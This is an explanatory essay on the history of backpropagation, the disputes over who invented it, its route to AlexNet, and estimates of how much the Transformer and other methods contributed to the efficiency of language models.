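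Werbos did have neural networks in mind. The online essay *backstory of backpropagation* quotes interviews that he and others gave years later, so the details depend on their memories. Werbos said that he worked out the method in about 1971 by turning Freud's idea of a flow of psychic energy into mathematics. His committee at Harvard first doubted that it would work and later called it too trivial for a thesis. One of the doubters was Larry Ho, whose 1969 book with Bryson some people now cite as the origin of backpropagation.

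Werbos also took the idea to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher. He brought recordings showing that neurons fire in bursts of varying strength, so a smooth function was a reasonable model of a neuron. According to Werbos, Minsky answered that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said the biologists were wrong. Werbos finally got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism to political data.

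Rumelhart, a psychologist, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer. When he explained it to Hinton, Hinton told him it would fail because hidden units that all start with the same weights receive the same corrections and so stay identical. Random starting weights solve this problem. Hinton also expected gradient descent to get stuck at a local minimum, a point where every small change increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

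Rumelhart and Hinton gave the method little attention for the next two years. Rumelhart prepared slides on it for a 1983 meeting but chose to speak about something else. Hinton spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines before he returned to backpropagation in what he called desperation. None of his students would write the program, so he wrote it himself in a weekend.

Hinton's first test nearly put him off again. The network had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and it had to switch on the output that matched the input. Three on-off units have exactly eight patterns, so he expected one pattern for each input. The weights looked wrong, and he concluded that the method was not very good after all. Then he looked at the error and saw that it was zero, so the network had learned a code he did not recognise.

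### Who deserves the credit

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a learning procedure that computes derivatives quickly, and wrote that its ability to create useful new features set it apart from earlier, simpler procedures.

A problem called exclusive-or shows why this mattered. A unit should switch on if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the unit switches on when a × x₁ + b × x₂ + c is above zero, the four cases require

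c ≤ 0, a + b + c ≤ 0, a + c > 0 and b + c > 0

Adding the two conditions on the left gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0, while adding the two on the right gives a + b + 2c > 0, so no weights can satisfy all four. But if a hidden unit h switches on only when both inputs are 1, the output unit can use x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5, which is above zero only when exactly one input is 1.

A person can design h by hand for a problem this small. Rumelhart and a colleague also chose features by hand when they modelled the past tense of verbs, so that a single layer would be enough. Backpropagation allowed a network to find such features itself. It is the kind of general method that Yudkowsky expects to replace specialized knowledge.

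Others had trained hidden layers before the 1986 paper. Schmidhuber points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained deep networks one layer at a time from 1965, and that Ivakhnenko described one with eight layers in 1971. In 1967, Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent. He and a student built a five-layer network with two trainable layers, which formed internal representations. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* still credits the 1986 paper with showing experimentally that useful representations emerge from backpropagation, and with making the method popular.

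The paper cites four works, including one by LeCun but none by Werbos or Linnainmaa. Rumelhart later said that he had not known of Werbos's work and that perhaps he and his colleagues should have searched harder. Schmidhuber has objected for years to histories that leave out the earlier inventors. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he complained that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton had failed to mention these inventors in a review of deep learning. He admits that his own place in the field's history may look like a conflict of interest, though he does not claim to have invented backpropagation.

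Hinton doesn't claim to have invented backpropagation either. In a reply to Schmidhuber, he called press reports crediting him with it "completely wrong" (Synced, 2020).

Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as the invention. Schmidhuber gives priority to Linnainmaa, who first published the general and efficient algorithm. *backstory of backpropagation* prefers Werbos, because he had the idea early and influenced the researchers who used it, whereas almost nobody cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s. But Baydin and colleagues say that Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it, and that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker only after making its own discovery. If so, the burst of work after 1986 owed more to Rumelhart and his colleagues than to the earlier discoverers. The idea of backpropagation dates from 1970 at the latest, but most of its practical value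 came decades later, so there are several defensible dates for the breakthrough.

### What repeated discovery implies

Backpropagation had more discoverers than the dispute suggests. Griewank says that a chemical engineer used the method about five years before Linnainmaa, and that Bert Speelpenning discovered it in 1980 while trying to generate efficient computer code. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation, the family of techniques that includes backpropagation, perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in science.

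If we count only the chemical engineer, Linnainmaa, Werbos, Speelpenning, Rumelhart, Parker and Griewank, seven people discovered the method in about 22 years, on average less than four years apart. If any one of them had chosen a different career, someone else would probably have found it within a few years. For neural networks, Parker and LeCun had published by 1985, three years after Rumelhart's rediscovery. The count is rough, because historians look hard for forerunners of a famous idea and may read vague ones generously. Some of the seven may also have picked up hints from others without remembering it.

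This pattern suggests that the parts of backpropagation were already available and that its discovery did not depend on one person's unique insight. Anyone who knew the chain rule and had a long calculation to differentiate could have discovered it, and as computing grew, more people had such calculations.

But repeated discovery does not make backpropagation a small idea. It saves the same amount of computation in a network with a million weights whether one person discovered it or ten. Yudkowsky's example of a broad insight is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both discovered. An advance can account for a large share of a field's progress even if many people could have found it. Repeated discovery mainly weakens Yudkowsky's argument about one team gaining a lead over others, since a team can hardly keep a large insight to itself if others are about to find it independently.

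It is also easy to exaggerate how ready the components of backpropagation were. Rosenblatt, Widrow, Hoff and Minsky were among the most capable people in the field, and the mathematics they needed was almost three hundred years old. But they lacked a smooth unit, and some of them doubted that gradient descent would work on hard problems. Minsky still objected in 1991 that backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult, which would have been a reasonable objection on the computers of 1970. Two reasonable beliefs that turned out to be wrong kept these researchers from the method, and it is hard to predict when a field will give up such beliefs.

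Hanson can point out that backpropagation was of little use until people had smooth units, random starting weights and much faster computers. Because it depended on these complementary innovations, its share of progress is as hard to assign as it was with cracking oil. Even with them, backpropagation was slow to change AI, partly because the error signals in deep networks tended to shrink towards zero as they passed back through the layers.

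### Whether something else could replace it

Backpropagation's importance also depends on how well networks could learn without it, since an advance is worth less if there is a good substitute. Researchers have several reasons to look for alternatives. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), a study of energy-efficient training, notes that the method has dominated for more than three decades but prevents layers from updating in parallel, since each must wait for signals from the layer after it. Critics also doubt that brains could work this way, because a brain has no clearly separate phases for acting and for sending errors back.

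Another biological objection is that the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass. In the example, the signal to the hidden unit depends on w₂ = 0.5, which a real neuron would have no obvious way to obtain. Feedback alignment, one of the alternatives described in *HCL-FF* (2026), uses random or separately learned numbers in the backward pass instead. With 0.3 in place of 0.5, the derivative for w₁ would be −0.057 instead of −0.095, which would still move the weight in the right direction, but a negative number would move it the wrong way.

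Other methods give each layer its own target, strengthen connections between units that are active together, or replace the backward pass with a second forward pass. Experiments from 2026 show that such methods can train networks, at least on small tasks. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) assigns every unit to one of the possible answers and trains all the layers together without derivatives. Loverich tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) uses random trials to train networks of more than 20 layers and a simple Transformer, which learned to classify MNIST digits and to predict the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare.

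*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that uses random noise instead of a backward pass and came within two percentage points of backpropagation's accuracy on part of MNIST. Simple methods already do well on MNIST, so two points can be a large difference. If backpropagation gets 97% of the digits right, a method that gets 95% makes two thirds more errors. The method works by estimating the same gradient that backpropagation computes, so it changes only how the gradient is obtained.

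Size is the main difficulty for methods that estimate the gradient from random changes. Suppose a program tries k independent random directions in a network with n weights and combines what it learns into one small step. Compared with an equally long step along the true gradient, this step typically reduces the error by a fraction of about

√(k ÷ n)

With a million weights, 10,000 random trials give a step about 10% as good as backpropagation's, which takes only as much computation as two or three passes. The formula may underestimate random trials if only a few directions matter much. Zhao found that deep networks are highly redundant, which could be one reason his random trials worked as well as they did. But we can't tell from experiments on digits and Shakespeare whether the same would hold for a network with billions of weights.

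Some alternatives to backpropagation only need to work where it is impractical. Engineers are trying to build neural networks from physical components such as optical devices, which could save energy but make a backward pass hard to carry out. Most of these networks still learn on an ordinary computer. In *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated optical network with forward passes alone. If this works in real devices, it would add a use for neural networks, and backpropagation would remain just as valuable on ordinary chips.

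The human brain is the best reason to think that a full replacement for backpropagation exists. It learns an enormous amount and has far more connections than any network in these experiments. If it learns without anything equivalent to backpropagation, as many critics suspect, then at least one other method works at a very large scale, though nobody yet knows how to specify it as an algorithm.

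## Why backpropagation took until 2012 to transform AI

Backpropagation became well known in 1986, but most researchers in image recognition did not use deep neural networks until 2012, when one called AlexNet won a contest by a wide margin. During those 26 years, researchers learned how to train networks with many layers, chips became thousands of times faster, and collections of labelled images grew from thousands to millions. AlexNet depended on all three advances, so it is hard to say how much of its success was due to backpropagation.

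### Reading cheques in the 1990s

Networks trained by backpropagation were commercially valuable well before 2012. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits. NCR used it in systems that read cheques for American banks. The paper gives the volume as several million cheques a day in its abstract and millions a month in its introduction.

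In most recognition systems of the time, engineers designed by hand the part that picked out useful features of the image, and only the second part learned from examples. LeNet-5 learned to do both jobs from the pixels. LeCun and colleagues credited three developments: cheap computers with fast arithmetic, large collections of examples, and learning methods that could use them. The same developments largely explain why AlexNet succeeded 14 years later. In 1998 computers were fast enough and collections large enough for digits, but not for photographs of everyday objects, which vary far more.

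Larger networks generally need more examples. LeCun and colleagues give a rule for how much worse a network does on new examples than on the ones it learned from:

gap in error = k × (capacity of the network ÷ number of training examples)^α

where k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. A network with a thousand times the capacity needs a thousand times as many examples to keep the gap the same. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 weights and learned from 60,000 digits. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and in the 1990s nobody had a collection of labelled photographs to match.

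Most researchers moved to other methods, especially the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. An SVM's training problem has a single best solution, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. Many researchers feared that training a network would get stuck at a poor local minimum. LeCun and colleagues reported that this did not seem to be a major problem in practice, but they could not explain why. In their tests on digits, the best network got 0.7% wrong and the best SVM 0.8%, so the more predictable SVM was a reasonable choice.

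### The vanishing gradient

More layers should have given neural networks an advantage, but they often made the results worse. The reason is that backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's function on the way back. For a sigmoid, this slope, h × (1 − h), is largest when the output h is 0.5, and even then it is only 0.25. In a chain of units with weights of 1, each layer therefore shrinks the signal at least fourfold, and ten layers multiply it by at most

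0.25^10 = 0.00000095

or about a millionth. Typical values can be much worse. The small network in the previous section had a slope of 0.159 and a weight of 0.5, which together multiply the signal by 0.08. Ten such layers would leave about a hundred-billionth of it.

Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, analysed this problem, now known as the vanishing gradient, in his 1991 thesis. The layers nearest the input hardly change during training, so the later layers have to learn from a nearly random transformation of the image. Larger weights do not reliably help. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights push a unit's total far from zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat. If weight times slope exceeds 1, the signal explodes. At 1.5 per layer, it grows 58-fold in ten layers, and the updates become too large to be useful.

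The problem is worst in recurrent networks, because each step back in time acts as another layer. Even if each step keeps 90% of the signal, only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps.

The vanishing gradient explains only part of the delay. LeNet-5 trained well with seven layers, and AlexNet had only eight layers with weights. For convolutional networks, the lack of data and computation was probably the greater obstacle.

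### What each remedy contributed

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory cells. A cell adds new information to its old value instead of replacing it:

new value = old value + gate × new information

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its inputs. Because the old value carries over with a weight of 1, the error signal can pass back through many steps without shrinking. LSTM became a leading method for speech and translation, but AlexNet, which had no recurrent connections, did not use it. In 2015, residual networks applied a similar idea to image recognition by adding each block's input x to its output F(x). The slope of x + F(x) is 1 plus the slope of F, so the error signal can still pass back when the slope of F is close to 0. This let researchers train networks with more than 100 layers.

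Layer-wise pretraining, which later revived interest in neural networks for speech, dates from 2006. Hinton and two colleagues used it to train a deep network that got 1.25% of handwritten digits wrong, slightly fewer than an ordinary SVM did. In 2010 a Swiss group that included Schmidhuber reduced the error rate to 0.35% with plain backpropagation, a graphics processor and many distorted copies of the training digits. AlexNet did not use layer-wise pretraining either. As in speech, pretraining added little when researchers had enough labelled examples.

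A simpler remedy was to choose starting weights of the right size. Suppose each unit adds up n inputs of typical size s, using random weights of typical size w. Because positive and negative terms partly cancel, the total has a typical size of

s × w × √n

With 100 inputs and weights of about 0.01, signals shrink tenfold at every layer. With weights of about 0.1, they stay the same size. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out a rule for setting the starting weights that compromises between keeping signals the same size on the way forward and keeping error signals the same size on the way back. The rule takes one line of code. AlexNet's designers set the size of the starting weights to 0.01 in every layer, so they managed without this rule too.

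In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) used rectified linear units. Such a unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for every positive total. They report that a small network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with a conventional S-shaped function. Kunihiko Fukushima had used similar units in 1969. Their function has a kink at zero, which shows that the researchers of the 1960s needed a function whose slope is above zero over a wide range, but not strictly a smooth one.

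Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples. During training, it switches off a random half of the units in certain layers for each example, so no unit's output can depend too heavily on any particular other unit. AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training image and overfitted badly without dropout.

Graphics processors made it practical to train a network of this size. Chipmakers had developed them for video games, which require the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and neural networks need a similar kind of calculation. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts the computation used to train AlexNet at 4.7 × 10^17 operations. Two graphics cards did this in five to six days, whereas a mid-1990s workstation, at a plausible speed of 100 million operations a second, would have taken about 150 years.

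The data came from ImageNet, a project led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it contains over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, and people recruited online labelled the images by hand. The annual contest based on it used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The main earlier contest used about 20,000 images in 20 categories.

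Many of Li's colleagues thought the project was a mistake. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. They doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images. They may have been right about those algorithms, since entries without deep networks improved little in the contest's first three years.

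### AlexNet

AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which each unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. Its input was the colours of an image's pixels rather than hand-designed features. The network was too large for one graphics card's three gigabytes of memory, so its designers split it between two cards.

In the ImageNet contest, a program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winners of 2010 and 2011 combined hand-designed features with SVMs. In 2012 AlexNet had an error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

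| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Log share of the fall since 2010 | Share in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 4% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 18% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13% | 18% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 22% | 19% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 25% | 12% |
| 2017 | SENet (two years' progress) | 2.25% | 18% | 5% |

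AlexNet made the largest gain in percentage points, but GoogLeNet and ResNet both made larger gains on a log scale. The first row is less comparable than the rest because the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011.

AlexNet's gain also came in several steps. A single network had an error of about 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five networks lowered it to 16.4%. Members of the same Swiss group had already won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on graphics processors.

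AlexNet changed what other researchers did. More teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2013 than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. Nine of that year's teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate. AlexNet was not a breakthrough if a breakthrough must hold a long lead, but its designers had published their method, so other teams could use it.

### Whether it was a discontinuity

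The winning entry's error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the previous year's rate, AlexNet made almost four years of progress in one year, which AI Impacts would count as a jump of about three years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a jump of four years on a log scale and six years if progress is measured by the reciprocal of the error. All three estimates are below the ten years needed for a substantial discontinuity.

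This result is fragile because the earlier trend consists of only two contests. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 26.5% instead of 28.2%, AlexNet would have been more than 12 years ahead of the trend in percentage points. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier curve is entirely ambiguous. The calculation shows that AlexNet was not a leap comparable to the nuclear bomb, but it is hardly precise enough to distinguish a modest breakthrough from a good year of ordinary progress.

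### The 44-fold fall in computation

Researchers later found ways to match AlexNet with much less computation. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until they reached AlexNet's accuracy and counted the operations this took (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020). By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. They estimate that hardware became about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

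The improvement was moderately lumpy. GoogLeNet made the first reduction, which was 4.3-fold and accounted for 39% of the total on a log scale. The four later record holders each contributed between 5% and 25%. Each network combined several ideas, so the largest single idea probably contributed less than 39%. Trained networks also became more efficient to run. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reports that the share of images a network labelled correctly on its first guess rose from 56% to 79% by 2019, using the same number of operations per image as AlexNet.

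The exact factor depends on some minor choices. Hernandez and Brown note that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its designers had stopped there, the fall would have been 30-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the choice of target matters even more. A harder target makes newer algorithms look better, because an old network might need an enormous amount of computation to reach it, or never reach it. Using a model of 124 networks, they estimate a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of about four to 25 months. Over seven years, that range would mean anything from a tenfold fall to a more than ten-million-fold one.

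The starting date is a more serious problem for the dispute over lumpiness. The 44-fold figure begins with AlexNet, so it excludes AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown did not measure that advance, but they suggest that new capabilities like AlexNet's might be an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. On a log scale, a 100-fold gain from AlexNet would make up 55% of the total improvement through 2019, and a tenfold gain would make up 38%. The study therefore shows that progress after a breakthrough can be steady and fast, but it cannot show that the breakthrough was small.

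### When the shares do not add up to one

Deep networks and large data sets were much more useful together than apart. Every team in the 2012 contest had the same images, but the older methods still got about 26% of them wrong. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus trained a network much like AlexNet on a small collection with at most 30 images per category, and it did far worse than older methods. When they trained the same design on ImageNet first, it beat those methods on the small collection.

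Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new training method is worth 10 alone, fast chips and large data sets are worth 20 without it, and all three together are worth 100. There are several ways to divide the credit.

| Rule | Method | Chips and data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each is worth alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| What would disappear without it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Order of arrival, method first | 10 | 90 | 100 |
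| Order of arrival, chips and data first | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Average over both orders | 45 | 55 | 100 |

People who say that deep learning would be nothing without backpropagation are using the second rule. They are right, but someone could say the same of graphics processors, and the combined credit would then exceed 100. Crediting each advance with what it added when it arrived keeps the total at 100, but gives most of the credit to whatever came last. Backpropagation came before fast chips and ImageNet, so it gets little credit for AlexNet under this rule. It would have got more if ImageNet had existed in 1970.

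Averaging over all possible orders of arrival removes this accident of timing. Economists call the result the Shapley value. With two factors, A and B, it is

credit for A = ½ × (value of A alone) + ½ × (value of both − value of B alone)

Erdil and Besiroglu used this rule to divide the progress since AlexNet. They fitted a model that predicts a network's accuracy from its year, computation and data, then changed one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the results. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the progress and computation for 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger network from 2022, algorithms account for 42%, computation for 44% and data for 15%. These figures group all new methods together, so they don't show whether the algorithmic progress came from a few methods or hundreds.

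The Shapley value also depends on how finely a historian divides the factors. Suppose a result requires every factor, so each gets an equal share of the credit. If the factors are "the method" and "chips and data", the method gets 50%. If chips and data count separately, it gets a third. If the method is then split into backpropagation, rectified units and dropout, backpropagation gets 20%. Dividing the same history into more factors makes progress look more like many small steps than a few large ones.

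This difficulty disappears if improvements multiply independently. If one technique always halves the computation needed and another always cuts it to a third, their shares of the total gain on a log scale are 39% and 61%, whichever is added first. Researchers can check for independence by removing techniques one at a time. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train one of the efficient networks without batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's signals on a similar scale, it did not learn at all. Other improvements are less tightly linked. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who applied modern techniques to LeCun's 1989 digit network. These techniques more than halved its errors without extra data or computation, but a miniature Transformer performed poorly with so little computation.

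The 26 years between backpropagation and AlexNet fit Hanson's view that a big idea produces its value gradually. But as with oil refining, how much of the value lies in the small steps depends on the rule for dividing credit. The claim that a few large insights matter most also depends on that rule. Its defenders also have to explain why insights should get the credit at all, when faster chips, developed largely for video games, were just as necessary.

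We can avoid some of this by asking how long the field would have waited for a replacement. Losing layer-wise pretraining would have caused little delay. Without AlexNet, another team would probably have won with a similar network within a few years, since the Swiss group was already close. ImageNet might have taken longer to replace, because so few people believed in it. By this measure even backpropagation deserves only modest credit, since several people discovered it independently. But if nobody had ever discovered it, the field would have lost a great deal, because researchers still have no other method that trains large networks as well. The history therefore fits Hanson's view better if we count years of delay, but Yudkowsky's if we count what the field could never have done without the idea.

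## Large and small steps behind today's language models

Researchers can train an old kind of language model beside a modern one and measure how much worse it performs. One team did this and attributed 72% of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, on a log scale, to a single design, the Transformer. No single step in speech or image recognition accounted for such a large share. But the 72% figure depends on a very long extrapolation and on counting the Transformer as one step.

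### Measuring a step in computation

Researchers usually measure such an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training computation needed for a given performance. If the old method needs 8 × 10^20 arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10^20, the gain is 4. A developer could instead use the same amount of computation as before to train a better model, as the leading companies usually do.

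For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 5.3, the model does about as well as someone choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, since e^5.3 is about 200. At a loss of 3, the equivalent choice is among about 20 tokens.

This measure puts very different changes on one scale, but it misses any change that leaves the number of operations the same. It doesn't count FlashAttention, which speeds up training by using a chip's memory more efficiently, or training a finished model to follow instructions, which makes the model far more useful.

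### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from better methods without running old and new methods side by side. They collected published results for more than 400 models, added some tests of their own, and had enough information to use 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a formula that treats better methods as if they were extra weights and extra data:

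loss = A ÷ (effective weights)^α + B ÷ (effective training tokens)^β

A model's effective weights are its actual weights multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. Effective tokens are calculated the same way. A recent model can therefore match an older one that had more weights and more data.

In the published version, Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7.5 months. At that rate, it would halve 14.4 times over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a gain of about 22,000-fold. They call this a naive extrapolation, and they never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They put the halving time between about 2 and 22 months, so the gain over nine years could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 18 million billion-fold.

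The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. In a later review for Epoch AI, one of the same researchers concedes that this is clearly false. The review cites a critic, Parker Whitfill, who argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

The 22,000 figure combines the gains from all new methods, so it does not show how lumpy progress was. But Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's own gain at 9.6-fold, with a range of 4.3 to 34.5. On a log scale, this is 23% of the total, or nearly two years of average progress. That would make the Transformer a big step, but more than three quarters of the gain would still come from other new methods.

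This estimate assumes that a Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. The resulting gain rises only from 8.4 at 10^22 training operations to 9.6 at 10^25. If the real advantage grows quickly with scale, this estimate would leave out most of it.

### How a Transformer differs from an LSTM

Before the Transformer, most leading language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed number of memory cells. To use a word from 500 tokens ago, it must have preserved information about that word through 500 updates.

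In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier one through a calculation called attention:

1. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, which gives a score for each.
3. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by dividing each e^score by the sum of all of them.
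4. It multiplies each earlier token's value by its share, adds up the results and passes them on.

Suppose the network has reached "it" in the sentence "The ship was late because it hit a storm", and the scores for "ship", "late" and "because" are 3, 1 and 0. If we ignore the other words, the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%, so "it" takes most of its information from "ship".

A Transformer can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, because it doesn't have to finish one token before starting the next. This suits graphics processors very well. This parallelism saves time rather than operations, so the compute-equivalent gain doesn't include it and understates the design's practical value.

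### Changing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights, then swapped one component at a time for an alternative. For each swap, they measured the computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

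| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block | Normalising them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Ordinary gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | The encoding of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a more elaborate function inside each block | GeLU, a simpler one | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Standard layer normalisation | 1.09 |
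| Newer schedules for reducing the step size | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, which is what Hanson would expect. The combined gain was also smaller than the separate tests suggest. The team reversed four of the changes at once to make what they called a Retro Transformer. Based on the separate tests, efficiency should have fallen 3.55-fold. The measured loss was only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

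They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who replaced one modern part at a time with its older version would therefore overestimate how much each part contributes.

The complete modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this small scale. The team then multiplied this by rough figures from other studies: 2 for mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product was about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the earlier estimate.

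### Gains that grow with scale

The missing gain could come from scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more computation. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted the curve

excess loss = A ÷ C^α

where C is the training computation and the excess loss is the amount above 1.9, their estimate of the unpredictability in text that no model can remove. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

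A small difference between exponents can matter greatly. Set the two excess losses equal and solve for the LSTM's computation, and the gain is

C for the LSTM ÷ C for the Transformer = constant × (C for the Transformer)^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The last exponent is about 0.39, so the gain rises about 2.4-fold each time the Transformer's budget rises tenfold. If the two designs had the same α, the exponent would be zero and the gain would stay constant. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4.

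The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. The later changes therefore seem to help by about the same factor at any scale, and so does the switch to AdamW.

The other scale-dependent step in the study corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any budget increase into a larger model. With a tenfold budget, their rule gives a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times its previous size, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

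Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from this correction. It gives almost no gain at 10^19 operations, 1.2-fold at 10^20, 1.8-fold at 10^21 and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, which they take as typical for a notable model of 2023. The mistake hardly mattered until training runs became very large, which may be why nobody corrected it sooner.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Josephson's team added three improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights and found a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, whereas he puts the Transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. If these were the only steps, the Transformer would account for between 65% and 76% of the total gain on a log scale. He suggests that advances requiring a lot of computation account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

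An advance of this kind is hard to recognise early. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its value became clear only later. A small laboratory could therefore discover a very important method and reasonably discard it.

### The Transformer's 72%

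Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the 2023 budget and arrived at the following account of progress since the LSTM.

| Step | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, mostly mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All steps together | about 3,360 | 100% |

If this is right, a single design, the Transformer, supplied most of the measured gain from better methods, as Yudkowsky's side would predict. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the total gain is 6.5 times larger, but even if thousands of small improvements made up the whole difference, the Transformer's share would only fall to 59%.

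The extrapolation is the weakest part, because the largest LSTM in the experiments took about 10^17 operations to train and the 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times that. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent steps accounted for more than half of the log gain in every case. Epoch AI, which describes the extrapolation as heroic, reports that an earlier version of the study gave a total of more than 20,000 at 10^23 operations.

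The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might narrow the gap. They note that people long considered ordinary gradient descent much worse than Adam (AdamW's predecessor) for Transformers, until a later study found settings that made it nearly as good. On the other hand, they trained the models on passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts.

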